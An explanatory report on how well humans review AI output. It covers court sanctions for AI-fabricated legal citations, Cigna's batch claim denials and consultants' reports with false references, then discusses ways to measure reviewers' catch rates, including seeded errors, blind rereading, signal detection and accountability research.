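The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of a skipped check. The court had appointed Steven Howe at public expense to appeal a sentence in a drug-trafficking case. A member of Howe's staff uploaded the trial documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, which drafted the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours, then filed it.

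The judges became suspicious because the file was still named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited. The brief also described *United States v. Washington* as reversing an increase in a defendant's sentence, when the court had upheld the increase. The sources were real, as with the false *Zubulake* quotation described earlier.

Howe admitted that he had failed to review and verify the draft adequately. He said he spent six hours adding to the draft, which was ample time to look up three quotations. An oversight log that recorded only his time and edits would have made this look like a careful review.

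Three weeks earlier, the same court had sanctioned two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, who refused to explain how they had prepared their briefs. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) lists more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in appeals they filed after a dispute over a fireworks show in Tennessee. The court had ordered the lawyers to say who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. They replied that the order was void because it lacked a judge's signature.

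The Sixth Circuit never learned who drafted the briefs or whether anyone checked them. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the court also did not expressly find that AI had produced the errors. The judges held that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, whatever its source.

Irion and Egli claimed that legal privilege excused them from answering. Bush accepted that privilege can protect a lawyer's notes, earlier drafts and advice, but held that it does not cover whether and how someone checked the citations. A law firm that logs its citation checks may therefore have to show the log to a judge, at least in this court.

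*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, led to the largest US penalty in Charlotin's database. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) reconstructs the case from the two sanctions orders. Three briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained fabricated quotations. Stephen Brigandi, a California lawyer, was responsible for the briefs, but the judge thought his client, Joanne Couvrette, had probably used AI to draft them. Nobody explained what had happened, though Brigandi has since told the court he never used AI.

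Courts in Oregon require an out-of-state lawyer to work with a local one, which could have provided a second check. The local lawyer, Timothy Murphy, told the court that he skimmed the first motion three days after Brigandi filed it and did not review the later briefs. The judge ruled that Murphy had wilfully failed to participate, although local counsel do not usually have to check the other lawyer's citations.

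The two lawyers owe $110,204.38 between them. The judge fined Brigandi $15,500, charging $500 for each of the 15 fake cases and $1,000 for each of eight fabricated quotations. The remaining $94,704.38 covers the opponents' legal fees, of which Murphy owes 15%. The judge also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. They have appealed later rulings in the case to the Ninth Circuit.

### Delegated checks and AI checkers

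A firm can have a verification policy and still file a brief that nobody has checked. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) excerpts a California decision about a lawyer named Floyd, whose office required people to verify all AI output against primary sources. Floyd used AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial and asked his paralegal to check them. She thought he had already checked them, but neither of them did.

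The court found that the plan would have been inadequate even if the paralegal had followed it, because California's guidance requires a lawyer to review the output. It added that the quotations should have made Floyd suspicious, because they stated exactly the point he wanted to make, yet he had not found them when he researched the same issue for the trial court. A log would not show this warning sign, and a paralegal who had not done the earlier research might have missed it too.

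An Oregon lawyer whose office banned AI for legal research and drafting filed a brief with at least 15 fabricated citations. In the decision excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026), he said that he was ill and had delegated research to staff, who used an unverified search engine. He did not check their citations. The ban did not protect him, because AI-generated material can reach a brief unlabelled through a search engine or a colleague.

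National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark dispute in which a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. The repeated reviews added little because none of them reliably compared the citations with the actual court opinions. The judge did not object to using AI in legal research, but entered judgment against the lawyer's client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

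These explanations come mostly from lawyers trying to avoid punishment, who may have left out embarrassing details. A lawyer who forgot to check, for example, might say they had asked a paralegal to do it. The lawyers' admissions that they had not read the cases are more credible because they hurt the lawyers' own defence.

### What lawyers do after someone finds the error

Howe received a lighter penalty than Irion and Egli. He lost his pay for the appeal and his role in the case, but the court did not fine him. Irion and Egli must each pay $15,000 and together cover their opponents' legal fees and twice the opponents' court costs. The court referred all three for possible discipline.

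The judges appreciated Howe's prompt and candid response, while Bush cited the other lawyers' defiance as a reason for harsher sanctions. But the cases differed in more than how the lawyers responded. Irion and Egli had filed many more false statements, across three appeals, and both had been in trouble before for not being candid with a court.

The Ninth Circuit fined two immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. They had blamed typographical errors for nonexistent cases in their brief and repeatedly denied that AI could be responsible. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*, they had not vetted citations from unlicensed brief writers. Vaquill quotes the judges as writing that lesser sanctions might have been warranted if the lawyers had disclosed the use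 of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the brief.

*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026), a larger comparison of 100 recent US cases involving lawyers, also found that those who promptly admitted the error suffered serious consequences much less often. Nearly every lawyer whose error was highly material still suffered them. Part of the difference associated with prompt admission may arise because lawyers find it easier to admit to one bad citation than to twenty.

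*Parade of Horribles*, on the Washington State Bar Association's NWSidebar blog, describes an Oregon firm that included two fake citations in a brief. The firm acknowledged the problem quickly and took its own corrective steps, which satisfied the court. Such leniency gives lawyers a good reason to correct errors quickly, but it also makes skipping the check less risky for those who plan to apologise if caught.

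### Opponents who miss fake citations

The other side's lawyer is a second reviewer with a strong motive to find mistakes. Opposing lawyers identified the fake cases in *Couvrette*, and a footnote in the city's brief prompted the court's inquiry in *Whiting*. Doctors and loan officers rarely have anyone in this role. Even in court, the safeguard is missing when nobody opposes the claim, as in most of the Los Angeles debt cases described earlier, and it fails if the opponent doesn't check.

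Courts have begun to criticise lawyers who miss their opponents' fake citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* traces the trend to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California decision of September 2025. The court fined a lawyer $10,000 for citing fabricated cases. It also refused to award the other side legal fees, even though the appeal was frivolous, because that side had not alerted the court to the fabrications. In the Minnesota case described earlier, Judge Miller called it troubling that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, but did not sanction him.

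In a California dispute over custody of a dog, a lawyer for Leslie Ann Munoz cited two fake cases in a letter. The lawyer for her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, replied without noticing that they were fake and later cited them in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. On appeal, Torres argued that the judge had been wrong to rely on fake cases. The appeals court agreed, but held that Torres had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had submitted the order without verifying the citations.

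Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, objects that sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate is a slippery slope. A duty to check everything would also let a careless lawyer impose hours of work on an opponent, whose client might have to pay for it. Expecting lawyers to read the main cases the other side cites is easier to defend, because they have to read those cases to answer them and doing so exposes the invented ones. Courts can encourage this by withholding fees, as in *Noland*, without fining the lawyer who missed the error.

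### Whether sanctions have deterred anyone

Some judges think earlier penalties were too small. Bush justified the $15,000 fines partly by saying that smaller ones had plainly been inadequate, because new cases kept appearing. In *Couvrette*, the judge added legal fees to the fine because a lawyer who knows what the fine for a fake citation will be might choose to pay it rather than do the research.

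A rough calculation supports that concern. At the rate given earlier, confirming that the cases in an average appellate brief exist takes three to four hours, which costs about $1,000 at an assumed $300 an hour. The median recorded penalty is $3,000. Based on these two amounts alone, the check would pay for itself only if a lawyer who skipped it had at least a one-in-three chance of a penalty, and the real chance is probably far lower. But suspension, lost clients and public embarrassment can cost much more than $3,000, and a lawyer who bills by the hour may be able to charge for the check.

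Judges also punish similar conduct very differently, so lawyers can't easily predict the penalty. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that responded to false citations with a reminder to exercise care. One judge dissented, wanting sanctions.

Some lawyers kept filing false citations even after a direct warning. In *Couvrette*, the opponents pointed out two fake cases in April 2025, and the plaintiffs' next brief cited six more. In the New York trademark case, the court ordered the lawyer to explain his false citations, and his response contained another one.

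The evidence on lawyers in general is harder to interpret. Oregon's appeals court set its schedule of fines in December 2025 and fined a lawyer $10,000 the following March. In June 2026 the state's Supreme Court dismissed a petition because of false AI-generated citations (Buckley, 2026, *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*). But that petition may predate the March decision, since courts often rule long after a filing. The brief that led to the $10,000 fine was 16 months old when the court ruled.

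The number of cases worldwide has started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of his cases dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from earlier quarters.

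Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* supports his explanation, describing tests in which new language models rarely or never cited nonexistent academic sources. If better models are the main cause, false citations could become rarer without lawyers checking any more carefully. The remaining errors, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the point, may also be harder to catch.

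Charlotin's data could help separate deterrence from better tools as explanations. People who represent themselves have no licence to lose and may never hear about sanctions against lawyers, but they use many of the same AI tools. Deterrence would become more plausible if cases involving lawyers fell faster than cases involving self-represented people, while better tools would be the simpler explanation if both fell at the same rate. The quarterly totals combine the two groups, so for now there is no good evidence that sanctions have made lawyers in general check more.

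### Batch denials at Cigna

The best-known insurance case involves PxDx, an older software system that the health insurer Cigna used to review claims. The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that PxDx compared the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they didn't match, the software passed the claim to a company doctor, who could sign off on denials in batches without opening the patients' files. ProPublica calculated from company records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

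At that rate, 300,000 denials take only 100 hours, so the doctors can't have read most of the files. The average doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any particular claim, since one click could cover many claims. PxDx is still a rare case in which timing records are strong evidence that reviewers skipped the check.

We can't tell from the 1.2-second figure how many of the denials were wrong. Cigna said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool, not AI, and helped pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. It added that the review took place after treatment, so no one was denied care. Patients could still receive a bill they had expected their insurance to cover.

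The central dispute is whether these denials were clerical corrections or medical judgments that called for a doctor's individual attention. If a claim fails only because a clinic entered the wrong code, a doctor who reads the whole file may add little. But a patient can have a good medical reason for a test even if their diagnosis is not on the approved list, and a doctor could discover this only by looking at the patient's circumstances.

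No court had resolved that dispute by late August 2026. In Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation* (2026), lawyers for both sides told a federal court in California that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that they had begun questioning its witnesses. They proposed that the patients file their arguments for suing as a group on 29 October and that written arguments continue until March 2027. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and lawyers in the two cases are sharing the witness interviews.

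### False references in consultants' reports

Professional firms in finance have also had public failures, although the best-documented failures come from their consulting work. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The report, on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations, cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

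Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, exposed the errors after noticing that the report credited a law professor whose field he knew with a book he didn't recognise. Deloitte's reviewers could have found the same problem by searching a library catalogue. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) described a similar case at another large accounting firm.

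These failures resemble careless legal briefs more than careless financial review. A false reference is easy to expose and may leave the main conclusion intact, whereas one wrong figure in a credit memo or audit file can change the decision. Still, the cases show that a large firm's reputation and review procedures don't guarantee that anyone has opened the sources.

Financial errors of this kind are also less likely to become public. Anyone could read the Deloitte report and look up its references, but outsiders rarely see a bank's credit memos or the documents behind them. If an AI-written memo overstates a borrower's income and the borrower repays the loan, the bank may never discover the mistake. If the borrower defaults, the bank may blame the economy unless someone checks the original accounts.

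## What a log can and cannot show about the quality of review

Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 AI outputs, of which 30 are wrong. Reviewer A catches most of the errors and reviewer B misses most of them, but both override 3.4% of the outputs.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Right outputs overridden | 10 of 970 | 28 of 970 |
| Total overrides | 34 | 34 |
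| Override rate | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 24 fewer than the 30, or 6 | 6 fewer than the 30, or 24 |

An ordinary oversight log records only the total and the override rate. The easiest way to start filling in the other rows is to have an expert recheck the 34 overrides. The expert would find that 24 of A's were justified and only six of B's, which is enough to raise doubts about B. But the recheck doesn't give either reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer with 24 justified overrides might have faced 30 wrong outputs or 120, and the ones they missed are among the outputs they accepted.

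The expert could also recheck a random sample of accepted outputs. A sample of 100 would contain 0.6 missed errors on average for A and 2.5 for B. These numbers are too small to tell A and B apart reliably, because A's sample would have about a one-in-five chance of containing at least as many errors as B's. About half the time, A's sample would contain no errors. Even that would be weak evidence of good work, because a clean sample of 100 is compatible with nearly 30 missed errors among all the outputs A accepted, and so with a catch rate below 50%.

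*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a general rule for how many checks it takes to show, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below some level. The number is about three divided by that level, and none of the checks can find an error. Showing that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are wrong takes about 300 rechecks with no errors. Even A would usually fail this test, because a random sample of 300 of A's accepted outputs would include at least one of the six missed errors about 90% of the time.

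### Seeded errors

An employer can estimate a reviewer's catch rate with less rechecking by planting known errors. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. B would find about ten, with an interval of roughly 11% to 33%, so the employer could easily tell the two reviewers apart. The employer could not use this test to distinguish A from a reviewer who catches 70%.

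Fifty seeded errors are a lot to give one reviewer. If the employer alters one output in 100, a clinician who signs twenty notes a day will take 250 working days to review all fifty. Putting them in one batch of 1,000 outputs is quicker, but it raises the share of wrong outputs from 3% to nearly 8%, and reviewers may behave differently when errors are more common.

Airports have long used this method on a large scale. Their software projects X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer raises the alarm. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million of these false threats, which 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. The software added a false threat to 2.9% of bags. The officers knew it was scoring them, which can change how people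 work.

The researchers wanted to know how many images it takes to compare officers fairly. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers and not from luck. On average, a reliability of 0.7 required 125 images per officer, 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. A standard formula described these results well: multiplying the number of images by *k* changes the reliability from *r* to

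*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

By this formula, 50 images would give a reliability of about 0.48, so around half of the variation between officers would be due to chance. Testing with 50 seeded errors can therefore identify a reviewer as weak as B, but it is a poor way to rank a team of competent reviewers.

Officers who scored well on the projected false threats also did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But the officers found a smaller share of the real items than of the false ones, so an employer shouldn't assume that a reviewer who catches 90% of seeded errors also catches 90% of real ones.

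One reason may be that some of the false threats look fake. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, officers judged that 34% of a sample of projected images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Seeded errors in AI drafts would have the same weakness if they didn't resemble the software's own mistakes. Reusing errors the software had made would help avoid this.

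*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) measured how often radiologists missed cancers in daily practice, though it did not test whether they caught AI errors. The study added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. They missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, but the result supports the suspicion that experiments with many errors overstate how many errors reviewers catch at work.

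Each radiologist saw only about eight of the test cases, so the study measured the department's performance rather than each radiologist's. Testing departments may be the more practical use of seeded errors in a hospital or law firm. A department can review 50 seeded errors in weeks, and its catch rate is enough to judge whether the review procedure works.

The 50 normal mammograms were also important, because a reviewer who overrides everything catches every seeded error. A test therefore needs outputs known to be right as well. The airport study lacked usable data on false alarms, so its scores can't distinguish a perceptive officer from one who stops too many bags.

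### Keeping seeded errors away from patients and clients

Testing reviewers with a false dose in a patient's note is riskier than testing security officers with a false gun in an X-ray image. If a reviewer misses the false dose, it can hurt the patient, but missing the false gun can't hurt anyone because there is no gun in the bag.

Evans and her co-authors avoided this danger by inventing whole patients. They gave the test cases fictitious names and identity numbers and blocked the cases from official reports. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report, the system revealed that the case was a test. This works for radiologists, who seldom meet the people whose scans they read, but a family doctor would notice a draft note about someone they had never seen.

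To test a doctor during normal work, the hospital would have to alter the draft note for a real patient, for example by changing 5 mg to 50 mg. If the doctor signed it, the software would have to hold the note back and restore the right dose before a nurse or pharmacist could act on it. A fault in that step could injure the patient. The hospital could insert only harmless mistakes, but it would then learn little about whether doctors catch dangerous ones. Testing doctors on old notes in a separate session is safer, but they would know they were being tested.

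A law firm could plant a false citation in an internal draft and remove it before filing. Someone other than the reviewer would need to keep a list of the planted errors and confirm that each was gone, because a judge is unlikely to excuse a fictitious case on the grounds that it was part of a training exercise. A bank could likewise plant an error in a credit memo and remove it before the memo reaches the loan committee.

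There appear to be no comparable studies of lawyers or bankers at work. Lijo tested the idea in finance by having an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against companies' official filings, while controlling how often the briefs were wrong. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. People may respond differently, but the result suggests that reviewers need accurate information about how often their tool fails.

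### Telling errors apart and being ready to object

Reviewers may catch more errors because they have become better at recognising them, or merely because they object more often. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity (*d′*) is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion (*c*) is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before objecting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that review recommendations, points out that a single accuracy score can't show which of the two has changed.

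Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer overrides, which is the catch rate, and *F* the share of right outputs that they override. Then:

*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

The function Z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(80%) is about 0.84. Reviewer A has a *d′* of 3.2 and a *c* of 0.7. Reviewer B has a *d′* of 1.1 and a *c* of 1.4, so B is worse at recognising errors and more reluctant to object.

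Suppose B's manager demands more overrides, and B becomes as willing to override as A but no better at recognising errors. B would then catch 12 or 13 of the 30 errors instead of six, but would wrongly override about 100 correct outputs instead of 28. The override rate would rise from 3.4% to about 11%, which might look like more careful review, even though most of the new overrides would be mistakes.

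Seeded errors may have a similar effect. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, asked volunteers to find simulated tumours, which were present in 4% of images. In one arrangement, two people read each image. In the other, one person read each image, but the researchers added enough tumours that 44% of images contained one. With the extra tumours, people found more of the original ones but also raised more false alarms. The researchers found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell images with tumours from those without, and advised against a clinical trial. The volunteers were not radiologists, and few employers would seed errors so heavily, but an employer who seeds errors to improve review should check for false alarms.

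Software design can also shift the criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and one group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation.

Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Compared with people working alone, their criterion was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower with an explanation added. The group without recommendations had about the same criterion as people working alone, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for the group with a bare recommendation.

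Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias because a comparison of accuracy would miss it. It could matter a great deal in medicine, where doctors using two different tools might be equally accurate overall, yet one group might miss cancers while the other orders needless biopsies. But the study measured how readily people said a theme was present, not how readily they overrode the AI. It also found that expertise gave no protection, but it compared members of the public with different levels of knowledge, so this finding may not apply to doctors or lawyers.

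### Blind second review

A second reviewer can look for real errors, so none need to be planted. The check is blind only if this reviewer doesn't know what the first one decided. Ideally, they don't see the AI's output either, because the same plausible mistake could mislead both reviewers.

Radiologists have tried this on a large scale, but often without blinding. In the American College of Radiology's RADPEER programme, a second physician rereads a random share of scans and can see the first reading. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* reports that the two readings typically differ in fewer than 10% of cases. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* reports that disagreement can reach 30% or more in blinded studies. The difference may arise because radiologists are reluctant to criticise colleagues, or because research studies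 include more abnormal scans, which leave more room for disagreement.

The second reviewer also makes mistakes. *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* (Äijö, Elgort and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 radiologists who each misread 17% of scans. When a single reviewer checked their work and every disagreement counted as the first radiologist's error, the measured error rate was typically about nine percentage points too high. Taking the majority view of three reviewers reduced the excess to about three points.

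The problem is worse when errors are rare. Suppose a second reviewer rechecks 100 of A's accepted outputs, finds every missed error, and wrongly objects to 2% of the correct ones. On average they would report 0.6 real errors and about two false ones, so most of the objections to A's work would be wrong. A third person has to settle the disagreements before anyone draws conclusions about A.

Äijö and colleagues propose a correction that needs fewer reviews. Three reviewers read the same 300 scans, and the programme uses their disagreements to estimate how often a lone reviewer is mistaken. It then needs only one review for each remaining scan and adjusts the results accordingly. In the simulation, this brought the typical measurement to within one point of the true rate, though assessing the 100 radiologists still took 9,000 reviews.

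The main drawback of rereading is the time it takes reviewers. According to the ultrasound paper, a skilled radiologist would need more than 60 hours a year to reread 5% of just five types of scan. Many disagreements are also minor. In the studies of trauma scans covered by *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, first and second readings differed in 26% to 37% of cases, but in one of those studies the second reading changed the patient's care in only 2.3%. A measure of review quality should therefore count serious errors separately.

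### Judgment recorded before the AI's answer

Reviewers could record their own answer before they see the AI's, as participants did in most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the AI says 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. A log that compares only the AI's answer with the final one would record an override, even though the pathologist moved halfway towards the AI's answer.

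Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) moved about that far on average, and the AI seemed to influence them more under time pressure. Moving towards the AI is sensible if the AI is more accurate, so the log still has to be compared with the right answer.

The AI can also influence a decision when there is nothing to override. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one version of an AI listed treatment plans to consider. Clinicians who saw the list chose one of those plans 38.5% of the time, against 15.6% for clinicians without AI. Even when the listed plans were poor, the shares were 17.8% with the list and 1.8% without AI. A log would probably record these choices as the clinicians' own. The researchers could detect the influence only because they had a comparison group without AI.

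Reviewers can give their own judgment before seeing the AI's without losing much accuracy. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose cases with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. According to a summary of the trial, clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% when they used traditional resources.

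The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* also reports that when the AI went second in the trial, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, against 3% when it went first. The AI had instructions to reason independently but apparently copied the clinician. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore hide the clinician's answer from the AI.

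Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's output suits questions with short answers, such as whether a scan shows a bleed or whether to approve a loan. It makes little sense for AI scribes, because a clinician who writes the note first no longer needs the draft. Even when the answer is short, working unaided removes much of the time saved, so an employer might require it only for a random sample of cases.

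Whether a reviewer changes their answer is also an incomplete sign of whether they noticed an error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. When asked directly whether they agreed with the AI, they caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of its correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings almost as often after correct outputs (17%) as after wrong ones (21%). A log would be more informative if reviewers were asked whether they agreed with the AI and their response was recorded alongside their final answer.

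### Clicks, pauses and eye movements

Software can also record a reviewer's scrolling, copying and pausing. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such records reveal over-reliance. Its 77 participants used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information, and they compared each participant's actions with how far that information had affected their work.

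Some differences were easy to interpret. When planning the trip, people who relied heavily on the chatbot pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left it unedited. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times and sometimes corrected the result. They also tended to read the task carefully before starting.

Pauses were more misleading. In the equipment task, a long pause followed by typing and deleting a question to the chatbot was associated with high over-reliance. Some of these people had doubted the answer, asked the chatbot about it, and been persuaded by its reply. This might easily look like diligent review in a log, which would show the time spent and the questions asked, but they had not verified the answer because they had checked it with the same chatbot.

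The patterns are not yet reliable enough for judging individuals. The researchers' software found 154 clusters of similar behaviour, of which 54 passed their tests for consistency. Only 18 of those 54 were linked to notably high or low reliance. The pausing pattern came from nine people. Liu, Zhou and their co-authors say that they have too little data to build a predictive model, and that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour.

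Reading times in real clinics are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. They may have trusted the tag too much, or the tagged scans may have been easier. The researchers could not time the radiologists who worked without AI, so there is no baseline for testing these explanations.

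Even eye tracking may reveal little about the quality of a review. In the breast-screening experiment described earlier, readers did much worse with the AI than without it on cancers that the AI had missed, but their gaze hardly changed, so a supervisor watching them would have had trouble noticing that anything was wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it.

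Behaviour traces are more useful for deciding which outputs to recheck. A hospital could have a second reviewer check notes that a doctor signed within a few seconds, along with a random sample of the rest. It would need the random sample because a doctor can spend several minutes on a note and still miss an error.

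## What accountability research predicts about reviewers who know they are recorded

An oversight log can change a review even if nobody opens it, because reviewers who know about it may expect to have to explain themselves. Psychologists have studied this expectation for decades, mostly with students and without any AI. They have found that it makes people think more carefully only under fairly narrow conditions. Otherwise, it tends to make them agree with whoever is judging them or defend what they have already decided.

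Fewer accountability experiments have involved automated aids, and their results conflict. Reviewers also have reason to worry about raising suspicions, because research on auditors finds that supervisors give lower ratings to staff whose reasonable suspicions turn out to be unfounded.

### When having to explain a decision improves it

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers (2011), breaks accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under what rules and with what consequences. People behave differently depending on these arrangements. In the experiments the paper summarises, accountability sometimes made people's confidence match their accuracy better and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. At other times it made them put more money into failing projects or let irrelevant details distract them.

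In the standard review of this research, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care about accuracy and how people reached their judgments. Tetlock later told Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" have this effect.

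An earlier experiment shows why timing and audience matter. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to explain them to another participant. The researchers described that person as liberal or conservative, or said nothing about that person's politics. Everyone wrote their thoughts on each issue, either before or after stating a position.

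People who knew the listener's politics shifted their stated views towards the listener's. People who didn't know, and who wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, weighed more considerations against each other, apparently to prepare for objections from any direction. Those who had already taken a position put most of their effort into justifying it.

A doctor signing AI-drafted notes is often in one of the two less helpful situations. If the hospital bought the software to save time, the doctor can guess that managers want few edits. And if the doctor has to give a reason only after clicking "override", they are defending a choice they have already made. The table applies Lerner and Tetlock's conditions to oversight logs. Its entries are predictions, because nobody has tested these pairs of designs against each other.

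| Condition for careful thinking | A log that meets it | A log that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| People know beforehand that they must explain | Reviewers know that a colleague may ask about any decision | The first questions come after a patient complains |
| They don't know what the audience wants to hear | The colleague has no stake in whether the AI was right | A manager has announced a target override rate |
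| The audience cares about accuracy | Someone compares decisions with the scan or the reported case | Someone counts completed reviews |
| The audience cares about how they decided | The colleague asks what the reviewer consulted | The colleague asks only whether anything went wrong |
| The audience is well informed | A radiologist examines a radiologist's decisions | An administrator sees only totals |
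| The audience has a legitimate reason to ask | The employer has explained what the log is for | Reviewers discover later that the employer used it to rank them |

Professional experience doesn't prevent conformity. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

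Wording may matter too. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that changing a word or two can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand, and that people react badly to controls that treat them as lazy or incompetent. The on-screen question "What did you see that the draft missed?" might therefore get more thoughtful answers than the instruction "Justify this override", and this would be easy to test.

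### Answering for the method or for the result

Process accountability makes people answer for how they reached a decision, while outcome accountability makes them answer for whether it was right. A bank uses process accountability when it asks a loan officer which statements they compared with an AI-written memo, and outcome accountability when it judges the officer by the share of deliberately planted errors they find. Ordinary oversight logs suit process accountability because they record what the reviewer did but seldom whether the AI was right.

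Most laboratory studies find that process accountability works better than outcome accountability. Patil and colleagues cite experiments in which process accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly and abandon losing investments more readily. One likely reason is that demanding the right answer adds pressure without telling people how to find it.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability improved judgment only on fairly simple tasks, where each piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from the answer independently. Scoring a loan application against a checklist is roughly this kind of task. Process accountability did not help when the meaning of one piece of evidence depended on the others, as it often does in medical diagnosis.

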